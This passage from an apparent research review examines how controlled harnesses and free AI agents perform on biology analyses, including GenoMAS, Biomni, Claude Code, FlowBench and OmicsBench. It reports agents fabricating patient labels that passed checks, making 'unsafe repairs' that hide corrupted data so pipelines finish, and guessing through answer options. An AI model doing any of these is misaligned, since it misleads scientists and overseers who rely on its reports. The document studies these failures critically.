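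New experiments are a harder test than a second analysis of old data, because they can contradict a hypothesis that fits everything already known. Robin's result is therefore stronger evidence for its hypothesis than most of Kosmos's retests are for Kosmos's hypotheses. However, a drug that works in a laboratory may still fail in patients.

### What people had fixed in advance

All of these systems rely on structure. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists what people supplied to several of them, and the systems' descriptions show which stages the software sets in advance.

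| System | What people supplied | What the software fixes | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni | A question and data, sometimes with detailed instructions | A tested set of tools; selection of resources before planning | The plan, code and revisions |
| Kosmos | An objective and curated data, sometimes with named methods | Repeated cycles, a shared record, and reports with citations | The tasks in each cycle, the hypotheses and the code |
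| Robin | A research goal and laboratory work | Cycles of literature search and data analysis | The hypotheses it proposes |

The fixed parts organise the work but leave its scientific content open. For example, Kosmos must update its record after each cycle, but no rule determines whether it examines a gene or a metabolic pathway next. These systems have more procedural control than the word "autonomous" suggests, but less than GenoMAS, whose models choose from a prepared list of analysis steps.

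The structure of these agents may explain part of their success. Biomni beat the simpler coding agent by an average of 43% across eight kinds of task. Both agents could choose their own steps, so the gain came from Biomni's design and environment and can't be credited to that freedom alone.

### The argument from exploration

The argument for autonomy is that someone has to write a procedure before the analysis begins, but in open-ended research the right next step often depends on the result of the last one. A fixed procedure will then lack the necessary step, and an agent that follows it perfectly will miss the discovery.

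In the mouse study, for example, an expert could have written a procedure to find the most affected type of metabolism. After finding it, Kosmos also found that levels of the raw ingredients had fallen while those of the finished products had risen, and it tested two explanations. A general procedure would be unlikely to include that comparison between ingredients and products. Experts also could not write a procedure for every combination of analyses. The 1,900 recurring tasks in Biomni's survey give about 3.6 million ordered pairs, and even if only one pair in a thousand made sense, experts would have about 3,600 two-step procedures to write.

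Kosmos also invented a method when asked how certain genetic variants protect against type 2 diabetes. It ranked each variant by

score = P × (1 + C + E)

Here P is the estimated probability that the variant is the cause, C is the number of data types that agree with the effect, and E is the number of points given for evidence that the variant affects the binding of regulatory proteins. Kosmos built this score without being told to.

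Kosmos was free to invent its own score and choose how to test it. It reported that high-scoring variants had experimental binding evidence 3.3 times as often as low-scoring ones. This was a poor test because E already includes a point for experimental binding evidence, so the comparison appears at least partly circular.

This argument supports letting an agent choose its next analysis, but it doesn't show that the result should go unchecked. A harness could let an agent pursue any hypothesis and still require enough samples, possible temperatures, and a test on evidence that wasn't used to choose the hypothesis. Such rules could be written without knowing the research question in advance, and they would have caught several of the problems above. They would still miss errors that can only be recognised by understanding the particular experiment, such as inferring production rates from one-off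 measurements.

Some checks also matter more when an agent explores. If each of Kosmos's 166 data analyses tested one false hypothesis at the 5% threshold, about eight would look significant by chance. An agent that reported only its most striking results could write a whole paper about these false positives.

### Attempts that failed

*Can AI Conduct Autonomous Scientific Research?* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of two real-world tasks. A ChatGPT-written summary, *Can AI Really Do Science?* from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, concludes that current systems are better at talking about science than doing it. That conclusion is too sweeping, given Biomni's working protocol and Robin's drug candidates, and two tasks could not establish a failure rate for biology.

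*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to produce a machine-learning research paper with six agents, each assigned to a stage of the work. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents tended to fall back on defaults from their training data, drift from the planned method when it became hard to carry out, and lose track of earlier work. Dividing the research into set stages was not enough to prevent drift. The harness would also have to check that the code still implements the plan.

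In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The team concluded that agents could do the engineering but struggled with critical parts of the research. The same method would suit biology, because graders who have spent months on a dataset are more likely to notice a mistake than reviewers who see only a polished report.

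### Successes without a denominator

Published discoveries show that an agent can produce a good result, but not how often it does, because researchers choose which results to publish. Seven sound findings would make Kosmos dependable if they came from eight runs, but if they came from 800, someone would have had to sift through a lot of bad output to find them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several AI findings, but they call the full loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal".

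Reliability is also hard to judge from few attempts. Biomni's laboratory protocol worked on its one reported attempt, but that would happen one time in 20 even if such protocols worked only 5% of the time. Ten successes in ten attempts would be much stronger evidence, because a method that worked less than 74% of the time would achieve that less than one time in 20.

A useful denominator would include every run a team started, even those it stopped or repeated with a better prompt. For each run, the team could record whether it finished, whether its main conclusion held up, and whether a second run reached the same conclusion. There is little evidence on how often second runs agree. Mitchener and colleagues repeated one study, on the wiring of neurons, using models trained before the original findings appeared, and got the same main results.

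*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) shows that such reporting is practical. It covers 13 development runs and all five final runs of an agent that chose its own research questions. All five final runs produced a revised paper whose results others can recompute, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of an academic workshop. However, approval from an AI reviewer is weak evidence that a conclusion is true.

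A full count would also let researchers compare free agents with controlled ones. Suppose a free agent proposes 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and a controlled agent proposes 30, of which 15 are true. The free agent finds more true hypotheses, but a laboratory has to run an average of five tests for each success, compared with two for the controlled agent. If tests are cheap, the free agent is the better choice. Fang and colleagues point out that in biology each test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. A laboratory that can run only 20 experiments would expect four successes from the free agent and ten from the controlled one.

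## A guided system against unconstrained agents on gene expression analysis

The GenoMAS experiments compare controlled and free agents more directly, because Liu and colleagues gave both the same GenoTEX questions and written guidelines. With Claude Sonnet 4 as its only model, GenoMAS reached an F1 of 52.98%. On the same model, Biomni reached 14.82% and Claude Code 8.53%. But Claude Code reached 47.34% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, so much of GenoMAS's lead depended on which model the free agent used.

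### Questions that need two datasets

Only 132 of GenoTEX's 1,384 questions are simply about which genes are linked to a trait. The other 1,252 also require accounting for age (130 questions), sex (121) or a second trait (1,001).

A second trait is difficult to include if no dataset records both. Suppose the question is about epilepsy and has to account for hypertension, but the epilepsy study did not record blood pressure. The agent then needs a separate hypertension dataset. There it fits a model that predicts hypertension, c, from genes already known to be associated with it:

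c = Xₕβₕ + ε

The agent applies this model to the epilepsy patients, which gives an estimate ĉ for each of them, and adds the estimate to the main regression:

y = Xβ + ĉα + ε

Here y is the epilepsy label, X is the activity of the remaining genes, and α is the effect of hypertension. A labelling mistake in either dataset can make the final gene list wrong. GenoTEX pairs hypertension with all the other traits because it is so common. One badly labelled hypertension dataset could therefore affect dozens of answers.

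### How GenoMAS controls an analysis

GenoMAS has six agents. A "PI" agent, named after the principal investigator who runs a laboratory, assigns the tasks. Two agents prepare data, one from the Gene Expression Omnibus and one from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an archive of tumour data. A Statistician runs the regressions, a Code Reviewer checks code, and a Domain Expert handles biological questions. In the main version, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, OpenAI's o3 plans and reviews, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acts as the Domain Expert.

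Experts first write guidelines for the procedure that specify which steps depend on which, when a step applies and when to stop. The guidelines are in effect a dependency graph. A model splits them into "Action Units", each a self-contained task such as loading the data, extracting the patient labels or translating probe numbers, and people then correct the list.

Before each step, the agent receives all the code, output and errors so far and picks the next unit from the list. It can advance, revise an earlier unit, skip an optional one, or stop. If the harness can't read the agent's choice, it looks for the unit with the most similar name, and if that fails it follows a preset order.

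When an agent goes back to an earlier step, the harness restores the data and variables to their state at that point, so rerunning the step can't log-transform the same table twice. The harness keeps a record of the abandoned attempt so that the agent can try something else, and it limits how often the agent can go back.

The harness runs the code for each unit and sends the code and its output to the Code Reviewer, which approves or rejects the code. The reviewer does not receive the verdicts on earlier attempts at the same step, so a wrong first verdict can't influence the next one. The agent that wrote the code receives all the verdicts and may ignore suggestions it disagrees with. The harness ends this exchange after a set number of rounds, usually one to three, so the analysis can continue without the reviewer's approval.

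Biological decisions go instead to the Domain Expert, which receives the study's description and any relevant results and writes the code itself. If the code fails, the same model debugs it, so no second model reviews its work, including the patient labels.

### Finishing and getting the right genes

The table shows the main results. All the models used extended reasoning. A question that an agent failed to complete counts as an F1 of zero. The fifth column shows the average F1 on completed questions, which is F1 divided by the success rate.

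| System | Model | Success rate | F1 | F1 on completed questions | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenoMAS | Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.78% | 60.48% | 61% | $0.38 |
| GenoMAS | Sonnet 4 | 96.34% | 52.98% | 55% | $0.73 |
| GenoAgent | Sonnet 4 | 86.12% | 43.63% | 51% | $0.69 |
| Biomni | Sonnet 4 | 53.66% | 14.82% | 28% | $0.78 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4 | 12.14% | 8.53% | 70% | $0.70 |
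| Claude Code | Sonnet 5 | 99.42% | 47.34% | 48% | $0.35 |
| Human experts | – | – | 71.63% | – | – |

GenoAgent is an earlier system from the team that built GenoMAS. Biomni, which normally writes its own plan, received the same guidelines and Action Unit descriptions as GenoMAS, with no constraints on how it used them. It completed just over half the questions and did poorly on those, which suggests that many of its runs contained silent errors.

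Claude Code on Sonnet 4 completed only 168 questions but averaged 70% on them, close to the human experts. These questions were probably easier than average, so the figure doesn't show that Claude Code is more accurate than GenoMAS. GenoMAS running only on DeepSeek R1 completed 14% of the questions and averaged 96% on them, far above the experts, which also suggests that the questions a system completes are not representative. A fair comparison of accuracy would score GenoMAS on the same 168 questions. Without that, the 44-point gap between GenoMAS and Claude Code on Sonnet 4 is mainly evidence that GenoMAS completes more questions.

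Even with enforced steps and reviews, the harness also needed a model that could write good code and give sound verdicts. GenoMAS scored 45.53% when it ran only on o3 and 6.52% when it ran only on Qwen 3 235B. Turning off Sonnet 4's extended reasoning cut the score from 52.98% to 21.92%.

Liu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so we can't tell whether a second run would choose the same genes. The paper describes every run as covering all 1,384 questions, but no whole number of questions out of 1,384 gives the success rates reported for GenoMAS and Biomni (98.78%, 96.34% and 53.66%). Those rates match 81, 79 and 44 out of 82, while Claude Code's two rates match 168 and 1,376 out of 1,384. The GenoMAS and Biomni rates may therefore come from a smaller set of questions or from weighting. If the F1 scores also rest on 82 questions, a gap of 5 or 6 points could easily be due to chance.

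### What a newer model changed

Replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5 raised Claude Code's success rate from 12.14% to 99.42%, with the same harness and instructions. This is the highest rate of any agent in the comparison, so an agent no longer needs GenoMAS's harness to complete this pipeline. Claude Code also cost slightly less than GenoMAS, but took 483 seconds per question, compared with 307 for GenoMAS.

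Accuracy improved less than completion. With Sonnet 5, Claude Code completed nearly every task, but its F1 of 47.34% was still below that of GenoMAS with the older model. Liu and colleagues conclude that better models largely solve the problem of unfinished analyses but do not yet match the accuracy that the GenoMAS framework adds.

The experiment doesn't fully support the second half of that conclusion, because the team did not report GenoMAS on Sonnet 5. If GenoMAS still scored 52.98% on the new model, the harness would add about 6 points, which would favour the view that agents need less outside control as they become more capable. If GenoMAS matched the human experts, the harness would add about 24 points, which would mean that control becomes no less useful as models improve.

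The Sonnet 5 result has two further complications. Sonnet 4 had a fixed limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens, while Sonnet 5 used a high-effort setting that adapts to the task, so the amount of reasoning may have changed along with the model. GenoTEX's reference code and results are also public, so a newer model may have seen some of them in training.

### A wrong label with no error message

The portal hypertension study shows how an agent can complete an analysis and still get it wrong. The reference counts 40 of the 54 samples as cases, including 22 from patients with cirrhosis, which causes about 90% of portal hypertension in Western countries. Biomni wrote a function that labeled only the unexplained form of the disease as a case, so it counted the cirrhosis samples as controls and ended up with 18 cases and 36 controls.

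The incorrect grouping would not have caused any later step to fail. The labels joined to the expression data without gaps, the regression had the two groups it needed, and the agent could save a list of genes in the right place. Checking the balance between groups would not have revealed the error either, because Biomni's groups were more even than the correct ones.

The effect on the genes can be worked out from the group sizes. Suppose a disease raises a gene's activity by one unit, and the analyst compares the average in cases with the average in controls:

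| Gene is more active in | Difference with reference labels | Difference with Biomni's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both forms of the disease | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Cirrhosis only | 0.55 | −0.61 |
| The unexplained form only | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Biomni's labels weaken the signal from genes that matter in both forms of the disease, because 22 of its 36 controls have the disease. They also reverse the direction of the effect for genes that are active only in cirrhosis, so a biologist would conclude that such a gene is less active in patients than in healthy people.

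Written instructions did not reliably prevent this. With the short instructions, Claude Code on Sonnet 4 coded the three groups as 0, 1 and 2, which in a regression would make cirrhosis count as twice as much disease as the unexplained form. With the full guidelines, it coded cirrhosis as a control, and so did Manus, a commercial general-purpose agent. The guidelines include a step for converting the trait into a number but do not explain what causes portal hypertension, so an agent can follow every step and still lack the information it needs to code the groups correctly.

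Biomni also produced a version that dropped the cirrhosis samples and kept 32. This loses 40% of the data, but the remaining labels are correct, and the comparison answers a narrower question about the unexplained form.

The reference answer is also open to objection. The task named the trait only as "Hypertension", which usually means high pressure in the arteries, so a careful analyst could reject a study of the portal vein as irrelevant. But a patient with cirrhosis is not a suitable healthy control for either arterial or portal hypertension.

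We can't tell from this example how often each system makes such mistakes. Liu and colleagues took their detailed examples from three studies that GenoMAS had already processed successfully, so GenoMAS was bound to look better on them. Still, the other two studies revealed mistakes that simple checks would catch. In one, Claude Code kept raw probe numbers as column names under both sets of instructions. A deterministic tool could compare the column names with a list of known genes and reject the table.

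### Most of the gap arises before the statistics

When the agents started from expert-prepared data and only had to do the statistical analysis, Biomni's F1 rose to 89.23%, compared with 95.26% for GenoMAS. The gap between them was 6 points, down from 46 when they started from raw data. Several other general agents scored between 82% and 91%.

Unconstrained agents can therefore apply a well-described statistical method to clean data. They lose most of their accuracy earlier, when they choose datasets, interpret descriptions and build the table. A laboratory that already has a table it trusts would gain much less from GenoMAS than one starting with files from a public archive.

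The same test included two fixed scripts. One always used the Lasso and completed 99% of the questions, but its F1 was only 14.03%. The other always used a mixed model and had an F1 of 3.64%. These scripts are a poor test of rigid control, because the reference procedure chooses between the two models based on whether the data contain batch effects. A better test would be a script that made the same choice and followed the rest of the written procedure. It would probably score very well, since the guidelines already specify nearly every statistical decision, and it would return the same genes every time if its random settings were fixed.

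### Wrong labels in GenoMAS

To find out where preparation goes wrong, Liu and colleagues compared each agent's tables with the experts' tables. They used a score that multiplies three numbers:

table score = column overlap × sample overlap × average correlation

The overlaps are Jaccard indices, and the correlation covers the columns and samples that both tables contain. GenoMAS scored 91.15% on gene data but only 32.61% on clinical data (disease label, age and sex).

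The combined table's score of 89.13% hides the problem because a typical combined table has about 18,500 gene columns and at most a few clinical ones. If an agent labelled every patient incorrectly, the average correlation would barely change, but the regression depends more on the label column than on any single gene.

GenoMAS added further controls and newer models but barely improved on its predecessor, GenoAgent, at this step. When Liu and colleagues introduced GenoTEX, they reported a clinical score of 32.28% for GenoAgent running on OpenAI's o1. GenoAgent scored only 4.68% without its Domain Expert, so assigning biological questions to a separate agent had helped a great deal.

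Liu and colleagues read through GenoMAS's runs to find errors. One study took two samples from each of 20 people on medication for hypertension. GenoMAS labelled samples with readings of at least 140 mmHg as hypertension and the rest as healthy, which gave 16 cases and 24 controls. All 24 control samples came from people whose hypertension was under control at the time. GenoMAS had handled cirrhosis correctly for the same trait, so getting one study right did not ensure that it would get another right.

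In another run, the agent had to find patients with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, but the data came from a study of coeliac disease. The agent used a measure of intestinal damage as the label. In a third run, it was looking for longevity in mouse data. It labelled mice as long-lived if they were more than 365 days old when sampled, although age at sampling does not show how long a mouse would have lived.

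In two studies of atherosclerosis, the agent could not find usable clinical data and invented some. In one, it picked 40% of the samples at random as cases and made up ages and sexes. These labels passed GenoMAS's check on the balance between groups, and the harness saved the table as usable. The agent recorded in its notes that it had invented the data, so a person who read them could have caught it.

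A harness could prevent invented labels by requiring each one to come from a named field in the original file. Liu and colleagues propose a similar rule, along with checks that the study concerns the right disease and contains real controls, but those two checks would still rely on someone's judgement.

### Fixed and adaptable order

The team also removed parts of GenoMAS one at a time. They had done the same with GenoAgent on o1, so the table includes both systems.

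| Version | GenoMAS success rate | GenoMAS F1 | GenoAgent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.78% | 60.48% | 41.39% |
| Steps in a fixed order | 89.59% | 51.27% | 37.11% |
| No Domain Expert | 85.24% | 47.57% | 33.76% |
| One round of review | 91.76% | 46.61% | 38.96% |
| No reviewer | 56.23% | 24.98% | 14.58% |

The fixed-order version kept the guidelines, the reviewer and the Domain Expert, but made the agent follow the dependency graph in a set sequence. F1 fell by 9 points for GenoMAS and 4 for GenoAgent. This is evidence against rigid control as well as full freedom. If an agent discovers at step seven that it never extracted the patient labels, it can return to the extraction step when the order is adaptable, but under a fixed order it has to continue without them or try to fix the problem in the wrong step.

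GenoMAS can return to earlier steps to fix problems. In a leukaemia study, its code for extracting the patient labels did not work, and it moved on. At step seven, it detected that the labels were still missing and rewrote the extraction code from scratch. In an obesity study, it defined the rules for labelling patients but did not apply them, then corrected the omission five steps later.

About 6 of the 9 points that GenoMAS lost came from questions it no longer completed, and the rest from less accurate answers. Fixing the order of steps raised its cost per question from $0.38 to $0.48, because agents got stuck repeating errors, but lowered GenoAgent's from $1.96 to $1.65. The experiment stopped agents from both skipping steps and going back, so it can't show which restriction mattered more.

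Even with its steps in a fixed order, GenoMAS scored 51.27%, slightly above Claude Code, an unconstrained agent running a better model, Sonnet 5. The best arrangement on this benchmark was a predefined list of steps that the agent could reorder.

Removing the reviewer had by far the largest effect, but this probably overstates the value of an independent opinion, because the review loop also gives the agent a chance to fix code that has crashed. About 26 of the 35 points lost came from unfinished questions, as one would expect if repairing crashes was the main benefit. Testing a version that could retry after a crash but had no reviewer would separate the two effects.

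Further rounds of review seem to improve accuracy more. Restricting GenoMAS to one round lowered its accuracy by 14 points, and only about 4 of these came from unfinished questions. GenoAgent lost just 2 points from the same change, so the benefit of more rounds may depend on the quality of the reviewing model.

Reviewers were also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues describe a function in the GenoTEX breast cancer study that searched the histology column for the words "breast cancer". The column lists tumour subtypes, and no entry contained those words, so the function could not identify any cases. In one run the reviewer noted the problem but still approved the code. In another run with identical settings, it rejected the code and pointed to the histology column. Hiding earlier verdicts from the reviewer stops it from copying an old mistake, but it also means the reviewer can mistakenly approve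 code after correctly rejecting it.

### A benchmark from the same team

Haoyang Liu and Haohan Wang are authors of both GenoTEX and GenoMAS, so the GenoMAS team knew the test in more detail than the developers of Biomni and Claude Code did. This overlap does not make the results wrong.

GenoMAS's guidelines and tools encode much the same procedure that the experts followed to produce the reference answers. GenoMAS's F1 score of 60.48% therefore measures agreement with that procedure as well as biological accuracy, and is not the share of genes it gets biologically right. This matters less for the comparison with Biomni and Claude Code, since both received the guidelines.

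After GenoMAS failed many times to translate probe numbers into gene names, the team also expanded its dictionary of gene synonyms and added methods for particular types of microarray. These changes were sensible, but if the failures came from GenoTEX datasets, the final score partly reflects tuning on the test data. Testing GenoMAS on diseases that weren't used in its development would give a fairer result.

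In one comparison that does not depend on the reference answers, Liu and colleagues checked the genes GenoMAS identified for single traits against Open Targets, a database of known links between genes and diseases. The agreement was moderate, with an enrichment score of 0.53 and an estimated false discovery rate of 16%. Scoring the experts' gene lists in the same way would help show how much of the shortfall comes from GenoMAS and how much from the data or the procedure.

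GenoMAS also differs from Claude Code in many ways at once. It has a list of steps, a reviewer, a biological adviser, a library of tested functions, a gene database and a memory of approved code. Liu and colleagues credit the whole gap on Sonnet 4 to this combination. That is reasonable, but only some of these parts are procedural control, and the team did not test the system without the function library or the database to measure what those parts contribute.

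An earlier test suggests that good functions alone were not enough. Liu and colleagues gave 50 GenoTEX problems to GPT-4o and two general agents, MetaGPT and CodeAct, along with detailed instructions and all of GenoAgent's functions. None wrote working code to prepare data from the Gene Expression Omnibus. But those agents ran on much weaker models than Sonnet 5, so the result may not hold for current agents.

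The code memory complicates repeatability. In a session covering the first 50 datasets, GenoMAS reused approved code in about 65% of steps and saved 58 minutes. Reuse should help it treat similar datasets more consistently. But if a reviewer approves faulty code early on, the agent may apply it to many later datasets, and processing the datasets in a different order could give different results.

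### Two outside benchmarks

Liu and colleagues also tested GenoMAS on tasks that other teams had designed. In ScienceAgentBench, an agent must write a program that produces a particular scientific output, such as a figure or a trained model. On the benchmark's 27 bioinformatics tasks, GenoMAS and all the alternatives used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the code, except the generalist agent, which used o4-mini.

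| System | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GenoMAS | 17 | 63.0% |
| Benchmark's own self-debugging agent | 12 | 44.4% |
| Single attempt, no repair | 10 | 37.0% |
| The team's self-debugging agent | 8 | 29.6% |
| Public generalist agent | 7 | 25.9% |

GenoMAS came first, but its lead of five tasks over the next best system was not statistically significant (p = 0.227). The two self-debugging agents used the same model and basic idea, yet their scores differed by four tasks. With so few tasks, small differences in design or luck can look like a large gain in percentage points.

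GenoMAS had a further advantage because its repair loop received the benchmark's pass-or-fail result for its output, which scientists don't have when they analyze a new dataset. It could also use GPT-5 for planning and review and Gemini 2.5 Pro for biology, so procedural control was not the only difference between GenoMAS and the unconstrained agents.

In DiscoveryBench, an agent receives a dataset and a question and writes a conclusion. A language model then scores the conclusion from 0 to 100 for agreement with the known answer. The team used 20 biology tasks on freshwater fish and introduced plants. Nine of the questions revealed so much of the answer that a model scored about 70 without analysing any data, so the team concentrated on the other 11.

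GenoMAS scored 29.4 on those tasks, compared with 13.6 for a self-debugging agent and 8.1 for the benchmark's own coding agent. Without guided planning, its score fell to 11.1. Removing code review, the component that mattered most on GenoTEX, made no difference here (30.3). Working code is much easier to write for a small table of fish data than for raw gene expression files, and the hard part of these tasks is deciding what to analyse.

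The planning result rests on only 11 tasks, so getting two more tasks completely right could account for GenoMAS's average gain of 18 points. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the model that wrote the agents' code, although this was true for every system.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to a plan, made before the agent starts its analysis, that settles which other variables to control for. In the plant data, for example, an agent might need to separate the effects of how and when a species arrived. This supports careful planning but not necessarily a harness that enforces it, since an unconstrained agent such as Biomni also writes a plan before it starts.

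## Experiments that add or remove one control

GenoMAS adds several controls at once, so its lead over general agents doesn't show how much any single control would help another agent. Experiments published between June and October 2026 changed one control at a time across a range of models. The gains ranged from almost none to more than 70 percentage points, and were largest where agents had been failing at the step the control took over.

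### Naming the tools

In *FlowBench*, Kurjan and Cribbs (2026) tested agents' choice of tools separately from the analysis that follows. They ran 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in their own harness, FlowAgent, which lets them swap the model or switch off one component and keep everything else the same. An earlier preprint, *FlowAgent*, presented the harness as an adaptable alternative to workflow managers with rigid pipelines.

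Some prompts named the tools. For example, one asked for gene activity to be measured with the program kallisto and then tested for differences between groups. Other prompts gave only the data and the goal, such as a table of genes that differ between treated and untreated samples. A plan passed only if it contained every tool in a valid combination that the team had registered beforehand. One such combination is STAR, which aligns sequencing reads to a genome, and featureCounts, which counts the reads for each gene.

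In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, most models, including small and cheap ones, scored at or near 100% when the prompt named the tools, but every model scored between 44% and 57% when the prompt gave only the goal. The most expensive model cost 792 times as much as the cheapest, but spending more didn't improve scores with either kind of prompt. Cribbs concludes that a bigger model is unlikely to close the gap between the two.

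That conclusion may be too strong. All the models failed on the same block of prompts. They may share a knowledge gap, but the list of accepted combinations may also have been too short. If it left out a sound method that most models choose, those models would fail that prompt whatever their size. In CompBioBench, where agents chose their own tools and only the final answer counted, the best agent answered 83% of questions correctly, so a 50% pass rate on plans doesn't mean that half of the analyses would give wrong results. FlowBench has a separate part for the fidelity of final outputs, but none of the preprint's three main findings is about it.

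Naming tools in a prompt is a weak form of control, because nothing in the harness makes the agent use them. It also leaves the difficult choice of tools to whoever writes the prompt. A laboratory that runs the same analysis every week can make that choice once and then use a cheap model, but this approach doesn't help a scientist who doesn't know which tools suit the data.

### Dependency graphs, reviews and retries

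Kurjan and Cribbs also changed parts of FlowAgent and measured the structural completeness of its plans. Cribbs reports these effects:

| Change to FlowAgent | Structural completeness |
|---|---|
| Remove the dependency graph | Falls to 0% |
| Restore the graph and add one review for missing steps | Rises by 30.3 points to 100% |
| Add a retry in the same context after a failed validation | Falls by 23.7 points |

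The fall to zero may partly reflect how the score works. A plan might list trimming, alignment, counting and testing without stating that counting uses the aligned reads. A biologist would still understand the order, but a score that requires explicit links between steps would be zero. The result shows that FlowAgent's plans lose their structure without the graph, but not that their biology gets worse.

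FlowAgent's review raised completeness from about 70% to 100%, whereas models judging finished code in Cuadron and Gupta's software experiment did little better than chance. The review probably worked because it is easier for a model to see whether a plan is missing a step than to tell from reading a program whether the program is correct.

The retry made plans less complete but hardly changed the share that passed the test for the right tools. It ran in the same context, so the rejected plan was still in the model's input when it wrote a new one. The model may have fixed the part that failed validation and dropped something else, although the ablation can't confirm this.

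Capable models can also plan well without FlowAgent's components. Opus 4.7 with no bioinformatics scaffolding matched the planning accuracy of the strongest closed system, so Cribbs attributes that system's performance to its model. *Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* (Nawaz, 2026), a guide from the software vendor Ampcome, relays further figures from the preprint. Three agents built for biology, BioMaster, AutoBA and Biomni, reached 87%, 83% and 70% pipeline completeness, and the general coding agent Claude Code beat all three. These results favour general agents for planning, but they don't contradict the ablation, which shows only what FlowAgent needs to produce a structured plan.

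Retries did help in a later experiment. For *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) built 97 tasks from published studies and split them into 662 subtasks, many of which depend on earlier ones. The agent received the subtasks one at a time in a single session. In one condition it got no feedback. In the other, a deterministic program scored each answer against an answer key, and the agent could retry if it scored below 0.7, up to a total of three attempts.

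The feedback raised the mean score of each of the 14 combinations of model and harness by 0.09 to 0.13. Stronger models gained about as much as weaker ones. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode, went from 0.57 to 0.67, and the weakest model, Grok 4.3, went from 0.43 to 0.54.

Retries would probably help less in a real analysis. OmicsBench records the best attempt at each subtask and restores the files from that attempt before the next subtask, so a retry could raise the score but never lower it. FlowAgent's plans, by contrast, could get worse. The OmicsBench harness also needed the answer key to pick the best attempt, and a real analysis has no answer key. On subtasks with a fixed set of choices, Shaked and Nagisetty saw agents guess their way through the options.

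Most subtasks that failed at first still failed after the retries. Excluding the fixed-choice subtasks, agents reached 0.7 on 15% to 24% of subtasks at the first attempt and on 22% to 34% within three. If the attempts had been independent and the subtasks equally hard, agents would have reached 0.7 on 39% to 56% within three attempts.

A harness can copy part of this design without an answer key by saving the old version before a retry and replacing it only if the new version passes more checks. That would have protected FlowAgent's more complete plans, but it would not help with a wrong answer that passes every check.

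The OmicsBench failures also show where written instructions fall short. The most common problem was returning far too many or too few results, which made up 25% to 71% of the failure labels, depending on the agent. Some agents had applied their own statistical filter instead of the one in the instructions. A tool with the required threshold built in would make this substitution harder.

### Unsafe repairs

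Kurjan and Cribbs gave the models pipelines with faults such as a truncated file of sequencing reads, an empty input, or paired reads passed to a command for single reads. A model can correct a command, but retrying can't restore reads missing from a file. When a fault can't be fixed, the only safe response is to stop and report it.

Many models instead made what Cribbs calls an unsafe repair, a change that lets the pipeline finish although the data are still invalid. For example, a model might delete the incomplete last record of a truncated file. The alignment program would then run without an error on the remaining part of the sample, and the gene counts would look like those of a smaller sample.

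OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made unsafe repairs in 50% of cases, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%. Claude Opus 4.7 made none and correctly refused in 75% of cases.

These percentages could be based on as few as 12 attempts per model, since 5, 6 and 9 out of 12 give 42%, 50% and 75%. With only 12 attempts, a model that made no unsafe repairs could still have a true unsafe-repair rate of up to 22%. The large gap between o3 and Opus 4.7 is harder to explain by chance.

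Reasoning models were among the least reliable at recognising unfixable faults, although every model declined to answer questions about results when the evidence was insufficient. A model that declines to answer such questions may therefore still fail to stop a pipeline that can't be fixed, possibly because a broken pipeline produces an error message and clearing the message can look like success.

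A harness that only tests whether the last command succeeded will accept an unsafe repair. More retries could make this worse by giving the agent more chances to find a change that hides the fault. Cribbs recommends checks of file integrity and format that run independently of the model. For example, a program could compare the number of reads in a file with the number the laboratory recorded and stop the run if they differ. The fault test measured what models do without such a check, so the benefit of adding one is an inference, though a strong one for missing or truncated data.

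### Retrieving virus sequences

An agent can collect the wrong data from a working database, and stopping on a bad file does not help with that error. Studies of a virus often begin with a search for its known genetic sequences. Nasri and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, tested this step with VirBench, a set of 120 queries. Each agent attempted each query three times. An answer was right if the number of sequences exactly matched a count established by hand.

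The sequences come from NCBI Virus, a public database run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Its website can filter records by host, country, collection date, sequence length and other properties. Its programming interfaces support only some of these filters, so an agent has to download a larger set in pages and finish the filtering in its own code. The agent will miss records if it stops before the last page and keep too many if it applies a filter wrongly. Performance fell as queries became more complex, especially beyond three or four filters.

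Without help, Claude Sonnet 4 was the least accurate agent, with 16.9% of its answers right, and GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, with 91.3%. The team had written a program for these searches, called gget virus. When they added a sentence to each prompt telling the agent to use it and supplied its documentation, every agent reached at least 90.0%, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%.

gget virus takes over the part of the task where agents had made most of their mistakes. It first downloads short descriptions of the records, using the filters the database supports, and applies the remaining filters itself. It fetches fuller records if a filter needs them, and downloads the sequences last. For SARS-CoV-2 sequences released in 2025 that contain the surface glycoprotein, gget virus returned 115,987 records (3.8 GB). The database's standard command-line tool downloaded 9.2 million records (284 GB), which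 the user would then have to filter.

Some of the difficulty came from the database rather than the agents. In a test without language models, Nasri and colleagues ran all 120 queries every hour for a day. The two standard interfaces, with a filtering script added, succeeded in only about 88% and 90% of runs because the servers sometimes failed. gget virus, which retries failed requests and switches to other routes, succeeded in all 2,880 runs. Repeating a failed request is safer than prompting a model to reconsider its answer, because the model could make up a new one.

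The accuracy figures cover only runs that returned a usable count. Without gget virus, GPT-5.5 returned one in 344 of 360 runs, and about 314 of those counts were right. Counting the other 16 runs as failures would lower its score from 91.3% to about 87%. A matching count also does not prove that the agent found the right records, since wrongly including one record can offset missing another.

### How missing records change an outbreak's date

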